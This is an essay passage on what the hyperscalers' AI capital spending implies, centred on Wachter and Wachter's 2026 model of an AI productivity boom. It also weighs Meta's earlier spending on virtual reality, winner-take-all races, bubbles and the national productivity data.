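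Meta bet on another uncertain technology before its current bet on AI. It changed its name from Facebook in 2021 to reflect Mark Zuckerberg's plans for virtual worlds, and spent tens of billions of dollars on virtual and augmented reality. Virtual reality has not become the mass medium he hoped for.

This history makes Meta's AI spending less surprising, and so less informative. Zuckerberg controls most of the shareholder votes, so the board and other investors can't easily stop him. If he will spend heavily on a technology that may never catch on, outsiders should think it more likely that he would spend heavily on AI even if he seriously doubted AGI.

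But we can't tell from Meta's spending on virtual reality what odds Zuckerberg gave it, either. He may have thought it was a long shot with a huge payoff, which would make him the kind of leader the argument from convex payoffs describes, or he may have been confident and wrong. If he tends to be overconfident, Meta's AI budget could be quite good evidence that he expects superintelligence soon but poor evidence that it is coming.

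The AI bet is also larger than the virtual reality bet. Meta spread its virtual reality spending over many years, while it expects at least $135 billion of capex in 2026 alone. Being willing to lose the smaller amount doesn't mean Meta is willing to lose this much, so the budget may reflect more conviction than the earlier bet did. Even if Zuckerberg is wrong again, Meta's advertising and social media businesses could recover part of the money, which weakens Cahn's view that only AGI could explain such spending.

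## An estimate from investment data: Wachter and Wachter (2026)

Another way to learn what companies expect is to model how a sensible company invests and work out what would make it invest as much as the AI companies do. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) apply this method to the five hyperscalers. They estimate that the investment makes sense if productivity in the AI sector has risen about 2.7-fold.

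Wachter and Wachter use the investment data to estimate only the size of a productivity boom, not how likely the companies think AGI is. They choose the chances of further booms themselves, except for one, which they derive from share prices.

### How the model works

The model divides the economy into an AI sector and everything else. The AI sector's output depends on its productivity and its capital, which is mostly data centers and chips. Capital has diminishing returns, so a firm invests until the last dollar earns just enough to cover the equipment's loss of value and the return investors require.

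In any year there is some chance of a boom that permanently multiplies the sector's productivity. If productivity rises 2.7-fold, firms want 2.7 times as much capital. They have to install it a year ahead, before they know whether a boom is coming, so even the chance of a boom gives them reason to build more. The best amount of capital is

K = z × (α × Ω ÷ (r + δ))^(1 ÷ (1 − α)).

Here z is current productivity, r is the required return, δ is the share of its value that equipment loses each year, and α measures how much output depends on capital. Wachter and Wachter set α at one-third. The option term, Ω, adjusts for the chance of a boom:

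Ω = (1 − π) + π × e^((1 − α)ξ).

The yearly chance of a boom is π, which differs from the arrival probability p because a boom doesn't have to be AGI. The size of a boom is ξ on a logarithmic scale, so a boom multiplies productivity by e^ξ. A 2.7-fold boom has a ξ of 0.99.

Suppose firms see an even chance of a 2.7-fold boom next year. If the boom comes, they can't expand their data centers at once, so the return on each dollar of existing capital rises only 1.93-fold. Ω is therefore halfway between 1 and 1.93, or about 1.47. Raising that to the power of 1.5, as the formula requires, gives 1.78. So firms would want 78% more capital than if they saw no chance of a boom.

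### What $2,452 billion of investment implies

The five companies invested $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. For 2026, Wachter and Wachter use forecasts totaling $755 billion. For 2027, they estimate $1,090 billion from contracts, leases and supply agreements, because no company had given a figure. The total for 2024 to 2027 is $2,452 billion.

They treat 2022 as a normal year in which the companies only replaced old equipment. If equipment loses a quarter of its value each year, $155 billion of investment is enough to maintain a stock worth $620 billion. Now suppose that productivity rises by a factor X, and the companies expand immediately to match. In the first year they replace $155 billion of old equipment and add 620 × (X − 1) of new capital. In each of the next three years they have to replace 155 × X. So, in billions of dollars,

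155 + 620 × (X − 1) + 3 × 155 × X = 2,452,

which gives an X of about 2.7.

The required return cancels out of this equation as long as it stays constant. If enthusiasm for AI had lowered it from 15% to 10%, firms would want 22% more capital even without any boom. Wachter and Wachter think the required return has, if anything, risen.

Other assumptions change the estimate more. If AI capital loses only 15% of its value a year, because the buildings last much longer than the chips, the implied boom is 2.2-fold. In slides from May 2026, Wachter and Wachter report that it would be 3.4-fold to 5-fold if most of the expansion came near the end of the period, a timing that fits actual spending better. Newer forecasts make little difference. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, puts the five companies' 2026 spending above $800 billion. With $800 billion for 2026 and Alphabet's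 latest forecast of $300 billion for 2027, the implied boom is 2.8-fold.

A 2.7-fold boom in one sector would be far smaller than the change expected from AGI. If no other boom followed, the AI sector would grow from about 3% of the economy to 8%, and GDP would be about 5% higher by 2030. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on AI Investment* (2026), Jessica Wachter compares this with the information technology boom of the 1990s. A rise in what customers will pay for cloud computing could also affect investment in much the same way as a rise in productivity.

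On this model, a company that never expects AGI could have good reason to invest as much as the hyperscalers do. *The biggest bet in history*, by the LessWrong contributor who calculated that the hyperscalers need $667 billion a year, uses the same spending figures, depreciation rate and required return as Wachter and Wachter. It concludes that the hyperscalers expect AGI soon, a conclusion Wachter and Wachter do not draw.

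### A boom that has already happened

The calculation assumes that π was close to zero before 2028. That makes Ω equal to 1, so all of the extra investment has to come from a boom that has already happened. Wachter told The Capitol Forum that the companies were playing "catch up" with such a boom, but said later in the call that their productivity had to rise 2.7-fold by 2030 to justify the investment. Managers responding to a boom that has already happened may be able to observe it, but if much of it is still to come, they are betting on it, and how likely they think it is matters a great deal.

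For 2028 and 2029, Wachter and Wachter set π at 50%, which allows for another boom in 2029 and one more in 2030. They chose 50% because it is the point of greatest uncertainty. In the call, Wachter described it as a coin flip for a situation in which nobody knows. As evidence of this uncertainty, the paper cites forecasters on the website Metaculus, whose median date for AGI was about 2028, and a survey in which AI researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047.

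The 50% doesn't come from the investment data. Changing it to 5% would leave the estimate of a 2.7-fold boom exactly as it was, but it would greatly change the chances of these scenarios:

| Further booms | Chance | Addition to GDP by 2030 | AI share of output | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None ("moderate") | 25% | 5% | 8% | $441 billion |
| One ("transformative") | 50% | 20% | 19% | $1,186 billion |
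| Two ("singularity") | 25% | 58% | 39% | $3,192 billion |

In the moderate scenario, investment falls to about 40% of its 2027 level even though the first boom was real. A slump in AI spending after 2027 therefore wouldn't prove that the companies were wrong to spend so much earlier.

Wachter and Wachter can't assume that the yearly chance of a boom lasts forever. With a required return of 15%, expected profits would grow faster than investors discount them if the yearly chance of a 2.7-fold boom stayed above about 9% permanently, and the sector would be infinitely valuable. Pascal's wager has a similar problem, except that the infinity here comes from repeating a finite gain too often.

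Wachter and Wachter use the stock market to derive a 4% yearly chance of a boom in the years after the coin flips. Dividends on the S&P 500 index of large American companies were about 1% of share prices in May 2026. If investors require a return of about 8%, they must expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year. A 4% yearly chance of a 2.7-fold boom gives about that much growth on average, but so does a 0.8% chance of a tenfold boom. Wachter and Wachter can derive a probability from share prices only because they have already fixed the size of the boom.

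### Smaller chances of larger booms

The model's formula also shows how much a larger boom can make up for a low probability. The figures below are calculated from that formula, with α at one-third, and don't appear in the paper.

A 50% chance of a 2.7-fold boom raises the best amount of capital by 78%, while a 5% chance raises it by only 7%. But a 5% chance of a 33-fold boom also raises it by about 78%, because a boom that large would increase the return on existing capital about tenfold.

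The last column of the table shows the boom that would make firms want 2.7 times as much capital, enough to account for the whole $2,452 billion. It assumes that productivity hasn't risen yet and that firms see the same chance of a boom in each of the four years.

| Yearly chance of a boom | Boom needed for 78% more capital | Boom needed for 2.7 times as much capital |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 2.7-fold | 4.9-fold |
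| 20% | 6.1-fold | 13.5-fold |
| 10% | 13.5-fold | 33-fold |
| 5% | 33-fold | 87-fold |
| 1% | 330-fold | 920-fold |

Some of these booms are too large to be believable. Wachter and Wachter put the AI sector's output before the first boom at about $870 billion a year. A 33-fold increase would raise it to about $29 trillion, roughly a quarter of current world output. A 920-fold increase would raise it to $800 trillion, about seven times world output, so a 1% chance of a boom probably can't explain the spending.

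Wachter and Wachter also value Dario Amodei's "country of geniuses in a data center". They treat it as 300 million extra workers who each produce $175,000 a year, for a total of $52 trillion, or about 60 times the AI sector's original output. By the same formula, a 6.5% yearly chance of a 60-fold boom would explain all the investment. Over four years, that adds up to a chance of about 24%. So the companies could invest this much while thinking that the AI Amodei describes probably won't arrive within four years.

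The model is less favorable to long shots than the simple break-even condition, under which halving the probability of success doubles the prize a firm needs. In the model, lowering the chance of a boom from 10% to 5% raises the boom needed in the last column from 33-fold to 87-fold. A firm that has to build before it knows whether the boom will come can't take full advantage of an enormous one right away.

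Wachter and Wachter list among the caveats in their slides that they may be mixing up size and probability. They note in the paper that if companies had anticipated the higher chance of a boom before 2028, the estimated size would be "somewhat" lower. If companies had already seen an even chance each year from 2024 onward of another boom as large as the first, the same investment would imply a first boom of 1.9-fold instead of 2.7-fold. If they had seen a small chance of a much larger boom, as in the table, the investment might not imply that any boom had happened yet.

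So the companies could have made a reasonable bet on an unlikely boom and lost. Knowledge at Wharton's *Can AI Productivity Grow Fast Enough to Justify Big Tech’s Spending?* (2026) leaves out this possibility when it presents a choice between productivity nearly tripling and what may be history's largest misallocation of capital.

### The firm-by-firm check

Wachter and Wachter also consider whether a winner-take-all race has inflated the spending. They cite Dasgupta and Stiglitz's work on research races and accept that each company may be investing to win a larger share of the market than they can all have at once. Total investment would then overstate the productivity gain that the companies could expect if their forecasts were consistent with one another.

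To test how much this matters, Wachter and Wachter assume that each company acts as if it will be the only survivor in 2027 and apply the formula to each one separately. The implied boom ranges from 2.0-fold for Amazon to 6.1-fold for Oracle. They conclude that the companies must expect a large boom even under this assumption.

The check doesn't resolve the objection, because dividing the same spending among the companies can't show how much of it comes from rivalry. The check compares each company's new investment with its own investment in 2022, so the average of the five results, weighted by 2022 investment, has to be 2.7.

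The check also leaves out what a sole survivor would gain when its rivals disappeared. The survivor would need enough capital to serve their customers as well as its own, even if productivity never rose. The last column of the next table, which isn't in the paper, shows how much each company would have to expand to reach the $620 billion that all five together had before the boom.

| Company | Investment in 2022 | Investment in 2024–2027 | Boom implied by the check | Expansion needed to replace all five |
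| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon | $64 billion | $700 billion | 2.0-fold | 2.4-fold |
| Meta | $31 billion | $441 billion | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Alphabet | $31 billion | $579 billion | 3.1-fold | 5-fold |
| Microsoft | $24 billion | $534 billion | 3.6-fold | 6.5-fold |
| Oracle | $5 billion | $198 billion | 6.1-fold | 31-fold |

For every company, the expansion needed to replace the other four is larger than the boom from the check. If each were certain of being the sole survivor, the spending wouldn't require any rise in productivity.

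At most one of them could be right. If a company expected to earn nothing when it lost, Microsoft would need a chance of about two-thirds of being the sole survivor to justify its investment without a boom, and Amazon would need nearly 90%. The five companies' required chances would add up to more than 300%. Hopes of taking over the market can explain all of the spending only if the companies are far too confident, or if spending helps them win.

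The check excludes that last possibility by assuming no strategic interaction. But in the lottery contest described earlier, making the outcome depend more heavily on spending raised each firm's budget from $80 billion to $200 billion, with no change in the arrival probability or the prize. Applying Wachter and Wachter's formula to those budgets would wrongly imply a 2.5-fold productivity boom.

Wachter told The Capitol Forum that each company might be assuming it would win and "everybody else is going to be dead". The main estimate assumes instead that competition eliminates any profit beyond the required return. If the companies had enough market power to hold back supply and keep prices high, the same investment would imply a boom larger than 2.7-fold.

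### Bubbles, caution and productivity data

The estimate also depends on managers being roughly right about their own investments. When a listener on the call suggested that Wachter was simply assuming this, Wachter agreed, and said that companies investing without thinking about the future "would be a problem for our story". Wachter defended the assumption by saying that the largest American companies had invested quite successfully over about the past 20 years. The interviewer disagreed, citing Meta's spending on virtual worlds.

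If there is a bubble, the true gain could be much smaller than managers believe. Wachter and Wachter mention the fiber-optic networks of the late 1990s, and say that AI might prove less useful than it appears, so that customers wouldn't pay for more of it. In their slides, they therefore describe 2.7-fold as an upper bound on the true gain. They also call it a lower bound on the boom, because companies that expected more than the minimum return would have to believe in a larger boom. Both can be right if the upper bound refers to what will happen and the lower bound to what managers expect.

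Wachter and Wachter suggest that managers might also invest too little because they dislike risk, stay too close to past budgets or prefer a quiet life. A cautious manager would need to expect a larger boom before spending this much. Amodei's refusal to buy as much computing as Anthropic's growth might justify may be an example of this caution, although Anthropic isn't one of the five companies.

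The Windfall Trust newsletter *Brief #13* makes a similar objection, that the estimate is too high if companies are overbuilding or trying to get ahead of one another in a winner-take-all race. It treats the moderate scenario as the most useful for decisions and the other two as unlikely extremes. But the paper gives a 75% chance of at least one more boom. The disagreement is about the assumed coin flips, which the investment data can't settle.

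National productivity figures are a partial check on whether the first boom has happened. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* that AI's effect on total productivity growth still appears small, and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate the spread of generative AI. Furman (2026) thinks in *The AI Boom’s Two Engines* that AI is starting to raise productivity a little, but he calls the signs debatable.

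Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the boom isn't yet visible in productivity data. That is only weak evidence against their estimate, because a 2.7-fold boom in a sector that makes up 3% of the economy would add just 0.8 percentage points a year to GDP growth between 2024 and 2030. Results from the AI sector would be a better test, and Carollo and colleagues find that companies producing AI models have grown extremely fast.
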